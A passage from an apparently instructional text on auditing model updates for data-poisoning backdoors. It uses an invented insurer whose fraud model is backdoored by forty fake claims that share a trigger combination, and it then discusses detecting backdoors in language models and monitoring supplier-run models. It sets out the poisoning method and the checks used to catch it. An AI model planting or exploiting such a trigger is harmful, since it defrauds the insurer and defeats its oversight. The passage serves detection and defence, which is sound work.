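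For half the alarms to be correct, a single check with this detection rate can wrongly flag at most about 0.09% of clean updates. To show that the check's false-alarm rate is that low, the auditor would need to run it on about 3,300 clean updates without a false alarm, which is 63 years of weekly updates. For a small tree ensemble, the auditor can simulate clean updates by drawing random batches of claims from months nobody suspects. At ten seconds per update, this takes about nine hours. But random batches don't reproduce the changes in claims that hailstorms or new policies cause, so the real false-alarm rate will be higher.

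### One audit from start to finish

The following example uses invented figures. The motor insurer now updates its boosted trees every week with about 2,800 new claims. It keeps the full log described earlier and every version of the model, and sends the log's latest hash to an outside auditor.

| Check | When it runs | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the update from the log and compare the files | Every week, before release | A program blocks the release if the files differ |
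| Count combinations of three values among new claims | Every week, before release | Risk officer |
| Write each combination into 200 old frauds and count new payments | Every week, before release | Risk officer |
| Count combinations among deletion requests | Every week, before the insurer erases anything | Risk officer |
| Compare decisions on 5,000 fixed test claims | Every week, before release | Model team explains the differences to the risk officer |
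| Retrain without the suspect claims | After an alarm | Auditor |
| Test stored versions and replay old decisions | After an alarm | Auditor |
| Ask for proof that the claims are real | After an alarm | Fraud investigators |

The comparison on fixed test claims follows *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, which measures the share of requests that two successive versions handle differently. As *RADE* notes, a difference may be an improvement rather than a failure, so the insurer uses the comparison to find which decisions to examine.

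The risk officer works outside the model team and decides whether to release each version. Last week's version stays in service until the officer decides. The delay does little harm, because a fraud model one week out of date is nearly as good as a new one.

The insurer has set the count of new claims and the test on old frauds so that each wrongly flags 1% of simulated clean updates. If their errors are independent, then over a year there is a 65% chance that at least one raises a false alarm, but only a 0.5% chance that both do so in the same week.

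In week 7, both do. A hailstorm on a Sunday has produced 60 similar claims, and the new version has learned to pay claims like them. Retraining without those claims removes the effect. The investigators then check the weather records, call ten customers, and find that the claims are real. The risk officer releases the update two days late.

In week 11, both checks raise an alarm again. The combination "Sunday, seven years old, deductible 400" appears 41 times among the new claims, although the insurer would expect it about once every two weeks. The risk officer reads ten of the claims, finds nothing odd, remembers the hailstorm and puts the backdoored update into service without calling the investigators.

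In week 14, a broker asks the insurer to delete forty claims. The insurer usually gets 11 or 12 deletion requests a week, and these forty all share the three values. The insurer hasn't erased them yet and, now that it suspects fraud, keeps them as evidence. It trains the week 14 version without the claims but doesn't release it. The auditor then writes the combination into 200 old frauds and runs them through the stored versions:

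| Version | Triggered frauds paid, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Week 10 | 12 |
| Week 11 | 196 |
| Week 12 | 195 |
| Week 13 | 196 |
| Week 14, not released | 14 |

The auditor repeats the week 11 update without the forty claims, and the resulting model approves 12 of the 200. The auditor then runs the roughly 8,400 claims from the three weeks when the backdoor was in service through the week 10 and week 14 versions. Both versions flag 14 claims with the combination that the insurer had paid. The investigators ask the broker for repair invoices, look up the car registrations, and find that none of the forty cars exists.

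The auditor reports which versions had the backdoor, which claims caused it and whose account submitted them. The insurer's lawyers and investigators decide whether to accuse the broker. The insurer also changes its release rule so that the risk officer can close an alarm only with evidence from outside the model, such as the calls to customers in week 7.

### What changes for a language model

The insurer could use much of this process for its claims summariser, but the weekly checks would be harder to run. Repeating every update exactly would take far more computation than it does for trees, and the insurer can't test every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 72,558 words, the number that Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked, allows more than five billion two-word phrases. The auditor would test only the words that model diffing picks out.

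Setting alarm thresholds is a bigger problem. Nobody will fine-tune a large model 3,300 times to measure a false-alarm rate, and five or ten clean fine-tunes are too few to measure it. The insurer should therefore rely more on checking where its training text came from and hold back new versions longer.

If a supplier runs the model, the insurer can't do any of these checks on the model itself. It can test the interface for changes every hour, but at 8,760 tests a year, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms. In their hourly monitoring, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The insurer could use a similarly strict threshold and require the supplier by contract to explain every change the insurer detects and keep a copy of each version.
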